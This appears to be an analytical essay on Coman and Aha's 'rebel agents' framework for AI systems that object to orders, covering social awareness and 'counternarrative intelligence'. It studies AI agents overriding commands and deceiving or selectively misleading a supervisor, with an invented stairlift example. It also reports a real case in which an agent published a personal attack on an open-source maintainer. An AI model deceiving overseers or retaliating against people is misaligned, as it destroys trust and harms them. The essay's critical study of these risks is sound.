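# Alexandra Coman and David Aha on social awareness and counternarrative intelligence in rebel agents

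## What rebel agents are and where the 2017 paper fits

A rebel agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that can object to or reject goals or plans that others assign to it, or challenge how those others behave. The others may be people or machines. Refusal by itself takes no skill, since a machine that never responds to its user already refuses everything, as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. In a 2017 conference paper, "Cognitive Support for Rebel Agents: Social Awareness and Counternarrative Intelligence", Alexandra Coman and David W. Aha proposed two abilities that an agent needs to object well, at a moment when the objection can do some good and in terms the other side can weigh. Social awareness is, roughly, taking account of other people and agents before objecting. Counternarrative intelligence is the ability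 to offer another account of the situation that supports the objection.

Coman and Aha both worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, Aha as a researcher in its AI centre and Coman as a postdoctoral fellow. Coman had earlier been a doctoral student of Héctor Muñoz-Avila, according to Lehigh University's *Training intelligent systems to think on their own*, and first wrote about rebel agents with him. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Fifth Conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems, held in Troy, New York, on 12–14 May, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2017). The conference's call for papers, *CFP*, listed social cognition, emotion and personality among its topics.

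The paper came between two others by Coman and Aha. The framework described below comes from the earlier one, *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017). The short definitions of the two abilities are based on the abstract of the later one, *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018), and on a summary in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018).

### From game characters to a general framework

The idea of a rebel agent started in video games. According to *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), Coman and Muñoz-Avila coined the term in 2014 because they wanted computer-controlled characters to react more sensibly to a player's commands. Suppose a player tells a character with a "lawful good" personality to steal an item. A drama manager, which is a program that directs the story, assesses whether the command conflicts with the character's motivations. If it does, the character may refuse. In the 2014 definition,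 a rebel agent could refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan that it judged to be at odds with its own motivation.

The purpose here was believability. A virtuous character who steals on request spoils the fiction. The refusal has to seem in character to the player, but it doesn't have to persuade the player of anything.

In 2015 Coman, Kellen Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila proposed rebel agents within goal reasoning, which was Aha's field. By Aha's definition, an agent does goal reasoning when it keeps deliberating about its goals while it acts, and sometimes changes them. One simple model of this, goal-driven autonomy, has four steps. The agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect, hypothesises a cause for any discrepancy, formulates a new goal in response, and decides which of its pending goals to pursue next. A rebel agent also watches for discrepancies between what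 someone has told it to do and what it is motivated to do.

Rebel agents differ from most goal-reasoning agents in that they object while the operator is there to hear it. Goal reasoning is most useful when no operator is around, for instance in an underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks. Aha writes that most goal-reasoning agents depart from their commands only in a fully autonomous mode, and even then they stay within what the operator intended. A rebel agent might object because it has information that the operator lacks, or because it sees that somebody is in danger. This difference matters a good deal for the 2017 paper, because an agent that refuses a person who is present has to deal with that person as well as sort out its own goals.

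Aha and Coman considered the setting of the 2015 work limiting and generalised its definition of a rebel agent. Their rebel agent can object to or reject goals or the associated courses of action, and can challenge the general attitudes and behaviour of other agents. They dropped the clause about the agent's own motivation from the definition, though motivation returns later as a usual trigger of rebellion. "Interactor" is their term for the agent that a rebel agent rebels against. An Interactor may be a commander, an operator or a teammate, so its authority over the rebel varies widely. The two normally collaborate and share at least some goals, and the rebel agent has the potential to rebel but isn't rebelling most of the time.

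They also asked other researchers to treat rebellion as a separate process that designers can, but need not, combine with goal reasoning. The Advances in Cognitive Systems paper followed a few months later. According to Aha, the first of that year's two papers set out the framework, with its stages and factors, and the second discussed how social rebel agents can benefit from alternative narratives that justify their rebellion. The 2018 article in *AI Magazine* then presented a framework and the two abilities together.

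### Kinds of rebellion

Aha and Coman illustrate their idea with seven episodes from the life of a character called Cara, and only afterwards suggest that her name might stand for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". Three of the episodes show the types of rebellion. As a small child, Cara refuses a request from her parents and shows her anger. As a student, she takes part in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment and does not go along with the majority when it gives an obviously wrong answer about the lengths of some lines. Later, she leads a protest campaign on behalf of a social group she feels she belongs to, because she believes a dominant group is failing to uphold their rights.

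The framework sorts such cases along three dimensions, the first of which is expression. The child's rebellion is explicit, since anyone can see it. The student's is implicit, because she never directly refuses or criticises anything and protests only by stating an opinion that differs from the majority's. Other people can still hear implicit rebellion in this sense. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the term for a disagreement that the agent keeps to itself, although Aha co-authored it. The original definition is more useful for asking how to object well, because an objection has to be expressed to reach anyone.

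The next dimension is focus. Rebellion is inward-oriented when it concerns the rebel's own behaviour, as when the child refuses to do what her parents ask. It is outward-oriented when the rebel objects to the Interactor's behaviour, as the protest leader does. Aha and Coman also classify as outward-oriented some agents that Laura Hiatt and colleagues proposed in 2011, which decide whether to notify a human that he or she is deviating from expected behaviour.

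Finally, rebellion is reactive or proactive depending on who starts the exchange. It is reactive if the Interactor does, typically by making a request, and proactive if the rebel does. In proactive rebellion there is no particular request to refuse, so the rebel objects to a behaviour, an attitude or a state of affairs that it finds wrong.

Two of the possible combinations have names, which the authors adapted from the psychology of social influence. Non-compliance is inward-oriented and reactive. The agent rejects a request to adjust its own behaviour, like the angry child. Non-conformity is inward-oriented and proactive. The agent will not adjust its behaviour to fit in, like the student in the line experiment. The protest leader's rebellion is outward-oriented and proactive, and has no name.

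### The dispute over the word

Aha and Coman expected the word "rebellion" to cause trouble. Once Cara is a machine, they write, the popular story about her defaults to a robot uprising in which she is prone to violence and at least as intelligent as a human. Their subtitle is "Changing the Narrative", and they wanted to replace that story with a better one. In each of her episodes, Cara is in favour of something, whether the truth as she sees it or the rights of her group. They call this "a positive no", a phrase borrowed from the negotiation expert William Ury. They also wanted the link to human protest, which psychologists and sociologists have studied at length and which agent designers might learn from.

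Coman and Aha themselves raise the objection that "rebellion" may be too strong and restrictive a term for some of the attitudes in the episodes. They reply that they use it as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal, the rejection of tasks and similar attitudes. This is more a stipulation than an argument, and it probably won't persuade a reader who finds the word too strong for mere reluctance. They concede more to the charge that their picture is too human. They acknowledge that the episodes assume "a certain anthropomorphism" and that researchers could also study forms of rebellion that copy nothing in human life and arise from an agent's own architecture and purpose. In their view, AI rebellion shares features with human protest but doesn't have to replicate all of them.

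Later writers took up both points. In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn against confusing mere nonconformity with true disobedience, which they think requires the agent to have some understanding of the command it violates. Their concern applies to an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, who describe as rebellious a simulated drone that steers around hazard zones on its way to the place its user chose. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could build in "avoid hazard zones" as an ordinary safety constraint, with no exceptional deliberation, and that rebellious behaviour would arise when the drone concludes that it must cross such a zone to avoid a crash.

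Slavkovik and colleagues prefer the term "non-compliance" because they study agents that refuse an explicit command, and because they don't want to limit the reasons for refusing to a conflict with the agent's own motivation. Their objection about motivation applies to the 2014 definition, which is the one they quote, but much less to the broader 2017 definition.

Coman and Aha could have defended their broad term better by pointing out that narrower ones exclude some cases. Nobody ordered the protest leader to do anything, and the student in the line experiment has no command to disobey, so "disobedience" and "refusal" cover neither of them. Nor does "non-compliance" in the sense that Slavkovik and colleagues give it. "Objection" might have served as well and alarmed fewer people, but "rebel agents" has lasted. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) uses the term for planning agents that deviate from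 their assigned tasks on moral grounds, such as a search-and-rescue agent that could help other victims on the way to the one it was sent to save.

### Factors and stages

Whether an agent with the potential to rebel does so depends on motivating and supporting factors. Motivating factors provide the primary drive, as the wish for social justice does for the protest leader. Supporting factors help determine whether and how the agent rebels. Aha and Coman's main example of a supporting factor is efficacy, which comes from research on human protest and means the individual's expectation that rebelling can have the desired effect. Emotion can be either kind of factor, depending on the context. They offer no general list of motives because AI agents, unlike humans, do not all share one cognitive architecture. Their examples of motives include ethics and safety, solidarity with a team, and the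 believability of a character, which was the original motive in games.

Coman and Aha see a difference in information behind most rebellions. The rebel knows something that the Interactor does not, or the reverse. This may be a fact about the world that only some of those present can observe, or something subjective, such as the agent's own motivation, its memory of past events, or what it has learned about its teammates' strengths and needs. The two abilities in the title of the next paper bear directly on such conflicts, because the agent has to work out what the other side knows and explain its own side.

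The framework divides a rebellion into four stages, and an agent needs each ability at different points. Aha and Coman do not sort the stages by ability, but their descriptions make it fairly easy to do so.

Pre-rebellion covers the processes that lead up to a rebellion, chiefly observing and assessing changes relevant to the agent's motivation. In a team, much of what the agent observes is other people. At this stage the agent can also decide how it would frame a refusal to avoid jeopardising a long collaboration, which it can hardly do without some idea of how the Interactor will react.

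Rebellion deliberation is the weighing of motivating and supporting factors. Although it is listed separately, it can happen during pre-rebellion, when the agent decides whether to start, or during a rebellion, when it decides whether to stop. Slavkovik and colleagues report that in the 2018 version the agent also weighs inhibiting factors. Knowledge of others matters most in deliberation, because judging efficacy means guessing how somebody else will respond. Aha and Coman also suggest that an agent could model the Interactor's emotional state to judge whether the moment is right, or model its human teammates' emotions to decide whether to rebel on their behalf against an outsider. The framework doesn't require designers to include any of this, and the agent that Boggs and colleagues built deliberates by making a weighted random choice.

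Rebellion execution is the expression of the rebellion, and it begins with a trigger. The trigger could be a threshold, a single sufficient event, or a set of conditions. In one example of a threshold, a line of code sets off a rebellion when a "discontent" score rises above five. The agent might respond to the present state of the world or to a future it projects, perhaps with something like hope or fear attached. The expression may be verbal or non-verbal, or purely physical, as with a hand-held tool that resists its user's movement.

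The agent must now explain itself, because a score above five may trigger a refusal but gives the Interactor no reason to accept it. Aha and Coman assume that the agent will try to explain and negotiate "when possible and appropriate" when it protests, and they cite existing research on both skills as the means to a convincing and prosocial "no". Their framework has no component that would produce the explanation.

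Post-rebellion covers the agent's behavior after it rebels, as it responds to the Interactor's reaction. The agent may reaffirm its objection or let the matter drop, and it has to assess and manage trust and relationships. Trust can fall or rise after a rebellion, depending on what caused it and how both sides behave afterwards. The agent therefore needs social awareness to read the reaction correctly and counternarrative intelligence to have something further to say if it decides to persist.

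The authors compare the whole sequence to the three steps Ury recommends to people who have to refuse: preparing the "no", delivering it and following through. They add that stages may overlap or be missing. They close with questions, including how an agent might model and detect rebellion in others and use this in its own decisions, and what the ethical implications would be.

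## Social awareness: what an agent must know about others before it objects

As a working definition, social awareness means taking account of others' beliefs, relationships and likely reactions before objecting. In the abstract of their 2018 article, Coman and Aha name it as one of two "socio-cognitive dimensions" of rebellion, but they define only the other, counternarrative intelligence. The framework paper by Aha and Coman doesn't use the term or divide the ability into levels or kinds. It mentions most of what an agent would have to know about the people around it, but only in passing and at different stages of a rebellion. Putting those remarks together gives a reconstruction of the ability, not Aha and Coman's own account of it.

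### What the agent has to model

Before it rebels, an agent needs some idea of who knows what. Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux (2020), in *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures*, describe an agent that is helping someone cut down trees. The agent sees an animal that could hurt the person, who is busy logging, so it stops work and tells him. This only makes sense if he hasn't noticed the animal. If he has already seen it and knows that it is somebody's dog, the agent has stopped work for nothing. An agent that tracks only its own knowledge can't tell these two situations apart, but if it knows that it can't, it can at least ask before it refuses.

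The agent also has to know its rank relative to whoever it is refusing, because a teammate's suggestion may need only a counter-proposal, while a commander may be entitled to insist. It must know about third parties too. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that declines to mop up a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor later. If the robot is wrong about the other's schedule, it has no good reason to refuse.

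During deliberation, the main social question is efficacy, or whether the rebellion would achieve its purpose. Its importance depends heavily on the kind of rebellion. Efficacy should count for very little when a robot guide dog won't step in front of a car, because the dog achieves its purpose by standing still, whatever its owner thinks of it. An agent that objects to what somebody else is doing can rely only on persuasion, so efficacy should count for a lot.

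To decide when to object, the agent probably needs to judge the Interactor's attention as much as his emotions. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, notes that people may find a robot's questions intrusive if they come often or at inconvenient moments. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 in which people controlling several drones at once frequently failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. Such an operator badly needs to hear an objection but has very little attention to spare for it.

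An agent must also choose how firmly to word its objection, as two more of Cara's episodes show. As a new employee, she says she would prefer not to take a post that would teach her little. As an established engineer, she refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release, because a flaw could endanger the people who will use the product. The second objection is much firmer, as the stakes require, but because it is conditional, the supervisor can still end the dispute by agreeing to the delay.

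Aha and Coman think that people may trust the engineer's expertise more after this refusal, though presumably only if the flaw turns out to be real. If it doesn't, people will take her next warning less seriously. An agent that expects to object again therefore needs to remember how its earlier objections turned out and what the Interactor thought of them.

### The overstretched teammate

In another episode, Cara refuses a task because she believes it would put too much strain on her collaborators. She knows them well from observing them over a long collaboration, and she asks herself whether they can handle another task. Aha and Coman say little more about this case, but it deserves more detail because it depends on knowledge of other people more than the others do.

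Suppose Cara is a software agent in a survey team, and a manager outside the team asks her to take on an extra survey by Friday. She knows that two colleagues have worked late all week and that the manager hasn't seen this. She also knows that he sets the deadlines, that he has moved one before when somebody gave him a good reason, and that he is usually stressed until his morning meeting ends. So she waits until after the meeting, tells him about the late nights and offers to finish the survey by the following Wednesday.

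Without her knowledge of her colleagues, Cara would have no reason to object and would accept the task. If she lacked any of the other knowledge, she would still have a reason to object but would act on it badly.

If she doesn't know what the manager knows, she can't tell whether he has overlooked the strain or has weighed it and decided that the survey is worth it. Telling him about the strain may settle the matter if he overlooked it, but if he has already weighed it, she has to argue about priorities or give way.

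If Cara is wrong about who has authority, she may defy someone with the right to insist, or overload the team for someone with no right to ask. Aha and Coman don't discuss whether she also needs authority to speak for her colleagues, who might want the extra work. Her belief that they are tired doesn't mean they have agreed to let her object for them, so a socially aware agent would probably ask them first.

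If she doesn't know how the manager will respond, she may refuse, and he may then hand the survey directly to the two people she meant to protect. If she can't read his mood, she raises the matter before the meeting and gets a curt answer. If she can't judge how to word a refusal, she may make the right decision and still damage a working relationship that has to last for years. And if she pays no attention afterwards, she won't notice whether he has accepted her answer gracefully or quietly stopped consulting her.

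### Checking an order and modelling a mind

Researchers had built parts of this before 2017. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz set out a chain of conditions for a robot to check before it accepts an order. Slavkovik and colleagues list them as follows:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do the task now?
3. Goal priority and timing: is it able to do the task right now?
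4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do the task? (social)
5. Normative permissibility: would doing the task violate a norm? (partly social)

The fourth condition is social because the answer can depend on who is speaking. The fifth draws on shared norms, although a robot can apply a norm without knowing anything about the person in front of it. Researchers disagree about the third. Slavkovik and colleagues say Briggs and Scheutz leave out the possibility that the robot has its own schedule, but Mirsky credits them with considering competing goals, a reading that the condition's name supports.

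None of the five conditions concerns what the speaker knows or how he will react to a refusal. A robot could therefore check all five and correctly refuse an order that the speaker would have withdrawn if he had known one more fact.

Hiatt and colleagues had already worked on this missing part in 2011. Their agents use theory of mind, a model of what a person believes and intends, to decide whether to alert that person. The agents need this model because the same behaviour can have different causes. A person who skips a step may have forgotten it and need a reminder, or may have skipped it on purpose because of something the agent hasn't seen, and not need one.

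Mirsky and Peter Stone later combined the two ideas in a five-step model for assistive robots. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the safety of the person it guides, and interprets that person's immediate command. It then uses theory of mind to infer the plan behind the command, and checks whether the plan is consistent with both the standing goal and the command. If there is a conflict, it mediates by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

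Inferring the plan lets the robot object earlier. Mirsky describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself. The robot recognises that the route will lead to a crossing the handler can't safely navigate, and proposes a different route at once. Briggs and Scheutz's conditions apply to the current order, so a robot that relied on them alone might take the turn and then have to refuse at the kerb, when the handler has fewer options and more reason to be annoyed.

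*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models the human as a leader and the agent as a follower, gives theory of mind an even larger role. On this view, an agent can't accurately assess risk without a model of what the human intends and knows. That seems right, since an approaching car is much more dangerous to a pedestrian who is about to step out than to one who has heard it and is waiting. So knowledge of the other person can help an agent decide whether there is anything to object to, as well as how to object.

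### What experiments have measured

In the classic 2015 experiment on robot protest, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, a robot objected with increasing intensity to a task a person had assigned it. The main finding is in the subtitle, "Evidence for the Utility of Verbal, but Not Necessarily Spoken Protest". Putting an objection into words helps, but the robot need not say them aloud. This helps a designer choose between a loudspeaker and a screen, but it offers much less guidance on whether a robot objects better when it has a model of the person it is objecting to.

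Later tests of rebel agents mostly leave the person out. Mohammad and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios in a small simulated garden, where a robot had to kill invasive plants with herbicide and spare the native ones. Their rebel agent refused to spray where doing so would kill native plants, and it achieved a larger share of its goals than an agent that never refused. It informed the human of each rebellion and then dropped the goal. It was modeled on an agent built by Boggs and colleagues that asked for permission, but in that earlier design chance determined both the human's answer and the agent's own decisions.

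In 2026, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested simulated drones with a simulated user who picked destinations at random. Teams of five drones that replanned around hazard zones reached an average of 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations and never entered a zone. Drones that obeyed reached two or three and entered zones four to six times per run. The rebel drones did better without any social awareness, but the simulation could not have rewarded tact, because its user could not be offended or lose trust.

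Georgia Tech describes four experiments with human participants by a researcher named Scott-Sharoni, who expected people to listen to the agents they liked. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers. The pattern held when a voice agent advised people on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans.

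These agents gave advice but didn't refuse anything, and sounding human isn't the same as being considerate. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that a more agreeable objection is more effective. An agent that models its Interactor well might have to choose between preserving the relationship and persuading the Interactor.

### Tact, silence and manipulation

An agent that knows when its Interactor is tired, and which arguments have worked on him before, can use that knowledge to object considerately or to wear him down. Aha and Coman's own references show how close these two uses are. The negotiation research they cite includes a paper by Gratch, Nazari and Johnson called "The misrepresentation game: How to win at negotiation while seeming like a nice guy". They also mention that emotional contagion could spread a rebellion from one agent to others, and acknowledge that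 this might be a problem.

A less obvious danger is that the agent stays silent when it should object. If it objects only when it expects to succeed, it will say nothing to people who never listen, and a stubborn commander may be the person who most needs to hear an objection. An agent that cares about the relationship has another reason to keep quiet. Unchecked concern for people's reactions leads to roughly the behavior Mirsky recalls from a period when ChatGPT became excessively agreeable. That episode led its developer, OpenAI, to add tests for sycophancy to its quality checks.

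The best reply is that an agent ignorant of other people would be clumsier but no more honest. The person in the logging example would be no safer with an agent that didn't know what he could see. What matters is which decisions the knowledge is allowed to influence. A designer could let the agent consider what the Interactor believes and intends when it judges whether to object, since the risk may depend on these. The agent would use the Interactor's mood only to choose its timing and wording, and it wouldn't use his weaknesses at all.

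Outside checks can support such a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues want the agent to give reasons for every refusal, and they would let a person override many refusals, but not those that protect bystanders such as nearby workers. In related work, Slavkovik separates the agent's own reasoning from an outside assessment of its behaviour, which sorts disobedience into direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. An agent that had charmed its operator would still have to pass this outside assessment.

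These checks work much better against manipulation than against silence, because people can see a refusal and examine the reasons for it, but an objection the agent decided not to make leaves nothing to examine. To catch those, a designer would have to make the agent record the objections it considered and dropped, and give the record to someone other than the Interactor. A simpler safeguard is to forbid the agent from dropping a safety objection because it is unlikely to succeed, while still letting it change how it objects for that reason.

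## Counternarrative intelligence: giving another account of the situation to justify an objection

In the abstract of their 2018 article, Coman and Aha define counternarrative intelligence as the ability to produce other accounts of a situation and use them, "either sincerely or deceptively", to support, express or justify a rebellion. The inclusion of deception is surprising, because an agent that deceives the people it refuses sounds a lot like the robot in the stories Coman and Aha wanted to replace.

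### Narratives and counternarratives

A narrator selects events, puts them in order and supplies the motives. In a second experiment by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a simulated player sends a game character to collect gold on a grid that also contains monsters. The character walks around the monsters and gives up any gold with a monster on it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this trait cowardly. Somebody else could equally well call the same moves prudent, and could point out that this character never died and collected the most gold, while a character that followed orders died in more than half of the games.

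In narrative studies, a counternarrative is a story that people tell against a dominant one. *Considering Counter-Narratives*, a 2004 collection edited by Michael Bamberg and Molly Andrews, uses the term for stories that resist what a culture takes for granted. Cara's protest campaign comes close to this. For most rebel agents, the dominant story is just the account of the situation that makes the order seem reasonable.

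Producing a counternarrative and using one are separate skills. An agent might compose a good account but give it to the wrong person, or it might repeat one that a colleague composed. Using one well also requires a model of the listener.

Coman and Aha don't explain in the abstract how supporting, expressing and justifying differ, but another of Cara's episodes suggests how they might. She is acting in a high-school film and argues with the director about how to deliver her lines. If she tells him her character is frightened at this point, not angry, her account expresses the objection. If she adds that the next scene makes no sense otherwise, her account also justifies the objection. If she tells the rest of the cast and they take her side, it supports the objection. She could also win the cast over with a story that portrays the director as a tyrant, which would support her rebellion without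 justifying it.

### The engineer and the release date

The choice of account matters more when Cara, as an engineer, demands that her supervisor delay the release of a dangerous product. Aha and Coman don't say what the product is or how she argues her case, so suppose it is a stairlift.

The supervisor has a reasonable account of his own. The stairlift has passed its certification test. In the company's trials the brake failed in 3 of 400 runs, each time with the battery nearly empty. Every product ships with a few known faults, the first software update will fix this one, and customers expect delivery on 1 June. On this account, a delay would let many people down because of a rare failure.

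Cara could answer him sincerely. She accepts his facts and adds that the certifier tests with a full battery, so the pass doesn't rule out this fault. The customers most likely to let the battery run down are people who live alone and forget things, and one of them could die in a fall before any update arrives. She admits she doesn't know how often the brake would fail in people's homes. She asks for two weeks to redesign it and mentions that a small change, stopping the lift from starting on a low battery, would remove most of the danger by Friday.

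She could also be selective. She truthfully tells him that the brake failed three times in trials, that most customers are over eighty, and that a fall downstairs can kill. She leaves out the 400 runs, the low battery and the Friday fix, because she wants her two weeks. He concludes that the brake is generally unreliable and that only a long delay will do.

Or she could make something up, and tell him that the certifier has just phoned and is about to withdraw its approval.

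He would probably find the phone call the most persuasive, since he can argue with Cara about probabilities but not with a certifier. The sincere account may well be the least persuasive, because it gives him a good reason to refuse the two weeks. An honest speaker has to stick to the facts and can't fit the story to the listener as a dishonest one can. So a designer who rewarded an agent only for winning its objections would discourage it from being sincere.

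To pick out the honest account, the supervisor would have to compare what Cara said with the trial records and with what she believed when she said it. Listening carefully would not be enough. If she had misread the records, her account could be sincere but false.

The false story about the phone call matters even if it keeps the dangerous stairlift off the market. A supervisor who believes it can't weigh safety against delay, because he doesn't know he is choosing between them. When he rings the certifier and learns the truth, he may release the stairlift the same day.

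### Explanations, excuses and lies

A counternarrative differs from an explanation, which is an account of the reasons that led the agent to its decision. Suppose Cara is a program with a rule that makes her stop work whenever a brake test fails. That rule explains her refusal. Her account of forgetful customers may be true, and an excellent reason to delay, even if it played no part in her decision. If concern for those customers did move her, the same account is both a counternarrative and an explanation. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (2018), start from the fact that people and agents often have different knowledge of the world and of their objectives. This difference gives an agent a reason to offer both a counternarrative and an explanation.

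An excuse does not dispute the supervisor's account. If Cara says she can't continue this week because the test equipment has broken down, she accepts that the release should go ahead and asks only that nobody blame her for the delay. A lie, such as the phone call, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. Cara's selective account contains no lies, but she means it to mislead.

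When an agent chooses its statements by predicting what the listener will believe afterwards, its designer can rule out the phone call by forbidding it to say anything it believes to be false. To rule out the selective account as well, the designer has to require that the listener's beliefs end up closer to the agent's own on every point that matters to his decision. This rule is much harder to enforce, because somebody has to work out what the listener believed before and what he believes now.

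### Betrayal, revenge and justice as plans

In *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative* (2019), Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha proposed finding out what a listener believes by asking. Their proposal was for interactive stories, in which a player's actions help shape the plot. They began by defining betrayal, revenge and justice as patterns in the characters' plans.

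In the kind of planning they use, every action in a story has to help some character towards a goal. Actions also depend on one another. For example, a prisoner can testify only if somebody has first granted him a trial. When a character does something that removes such a condition, another character's plan may fail. If no other plan would reach the goal, that character drops that goal and adopts a new one.

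Their example is set in a prison. An inmate, Smith, wants to clear his name, and the warden, whom the player controls, agrees to help him get a trial. Meanwhile, Smith embezzles money as part of the warden's scheme. The warden then denies him the trial because he would rather retire rich. This counts as betrayal because the two had a shared plan and the warden blocked it to pursue another goal.

Smith can now seek revenge or justice. For revenge, he adopts a goal that will block one of the warden's goals, and slips errors into the accounts so that the warden can't retire rich. For justice, he aims to hold the warden accountable in whatever way the prevailing system of values provides. He reports the scheme to the tax authorities, and the warden is convicted. The warden loses his comfortable retirement either way. Amos-Binks and colleagues distinguish revenge from justice by whether Smith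 subverts that system of values or respects it.

"Justice" is a rather flattering word for what Smith does, though, since he carries out the embezzlement in their plan. A story in which he brings a corrupt warden to justice leaves out his own part in the crime, much as Cara's selective account leaves out the 400 runs. The formal definition includes only Smith's new goal and what the warden did to him, so it can't represent Smith's own wrongdoing.

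Amos-Binks and colleagues used QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, to check what story an audience takes away. QUEST represents a reader's understanding as a graph of linked events and goals, and predicts which answers the reader will find good. The researchers wrote twelve question-answer pairs for readers to rate on a four-point scale. Asked why Smith wanted revenge, readers should rate "because Smith was betrayed" as a good answer and "because he wanted to be exonerated" as a bad one. A reader who rated the second answer as good would have misunderstood the plot, mistaking the revenge for a step towards the trial.

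Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed this test but left the experiment with human readers to future work. It isn't clear whether they ever ran it. *Key Publications*, a bibliography of related research, lists a second 2019 paper by the same three researchers, "Intention dynamics of rebel agent behavior". When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, who include Aha, reviewed earlier rebel agents in 2026, they didn't mention the three models.

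Nobody in the prison story offers a counternarrative. The characters don't announce their rebellions, and Smith hides the errors he makes. So the models cover what rebels do and how an onlooker interprets it, but not how a rebel would argue its case. The test could still help researchers study that argument. A researcher could ask Cara's supervisor why she stopped work and have him rate "because the brake can fail on a low battery" as an answer. But if he had believed the phone call, he would rate "because the certifier is withdrawing approval" just as highly. The ratings would show whether he accepted an account, but somebody would still have to check whether it was honest.

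### The case against including deception

A supervisor can use an objection only if he can rely on it. If he knows that Cara's skills include deceiving him, he has to discount everything she tells him, including true warnings. This does the most damage when the agent knows something the supervisor cannot see for himself, because that is when objections are most valuable.

Coman and Aha give no reason in the abstract for including deception, although they do promise to assess the risks that rebel agents may pose. They could reply that describing an ability doesn't amount to recommending it. A definition of persuasion that covered only honest persuasion would be a poor one, and anyone who wants to detect deceptive objections needs a name for them. Deception also has harmless uses in fiction, where the idea of rebel agents began. For example, Smith's revenge would fail if the warden noticed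 the errors.

This reply addresses the charge that Coman and Aha endorse deception, but it doesn't help a designer much. In 2017 they presented counternarrative intelligence as a form of "cognitive support" for rebel agents, which suggests that an agent is better off with more of it. By their definition, an agent can gain more of it by learning to deceive better. Amos-Binks and colleagues noticed a similar tension in the earlier framework, which is meant for rebellion in support of something. They concede that Smith's revenge may not qualify.

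A designer should probably aim only for sincere counternarratives. But an agent that can compose an honest account of a situation has most of what it needs to compose a dishonest one, so the supervisor is better protected if he can check what the agent tells him. If Cara is sincere, she loses nothing by handing over the trial records with her account, and the supervisor can use them to see at once whether she has been selective.

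### An agent's attack on a developer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a counternarrative about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews proposed changes to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The developer Simon Willison recounts in a link-blog post of 12 February (2026) that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, then wrote a blog post about him and linked to it in its response.

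According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* (2026), the agent accused him of gatekeeping and wrote that he had closed the request because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It had also gone through his public profiles and past contributions. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin internet research institute, describes the result as a coherent narrative about an insecure man protecting his influence out of ego and fear of competition.

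Shambaugh gives the other side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to reduce the burden on its volunteers. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. After further discussion, the maintainers decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to accept from anyone.

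MJ Rathbun's blog post fits Coman and Aha's definition uncomfortably well, though Shambaugh wasn't writing about rebel agents. The agent hadn't refused an order, but the definition also covers agents that oppose other people's behaviour. Like Cara's selective account, the post was built around a roughly true claim, that Shambaugh had turned the request down because it came from an AI agent. It left out why the project had that rule, and the agent had no evidence for the motives it attributed to him.

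The post persuaded some bystanders, though not Shambaugh himself. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, but this is his own impression of a case he was involved in. He noticed that people generally sided with the agent where somebody had linked directly to its post, and less so where they had read his account or the full discussion. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, a later post in the same series, he says that he spent hours that same day drafting a reply to establish "a strong counter-narrative" to the agent's version. HIIG's analysis suggests that correcting individual claims may not be enough in such cases, because the narrative as a whole still shapes how people see the person.

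It is uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously, and AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the post in which Shambaugh weighs the operator's account. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and, in coarser language, to be decent to people. The agent published its attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh takes as evidence that it was running by itself. He puts the odds at 75% that it acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human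 was posing as an AI.

Even if the agent did act alone, it is hard to say whether its counternarrative was sincere or deceptive. Both words assume that the speaker has beliefs to report or hide. A planning agent like those in the prison story has an explicit set of beliefs to compare its statements with, but MJ Rathbun may have written what an indignant programming god would write, with nothing in the process to check whether it was true. Coman and Aha's definition has no term for such an account, which from Shambaugh's position was as harmful as a lie.

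### Developers' rules on honest refusal

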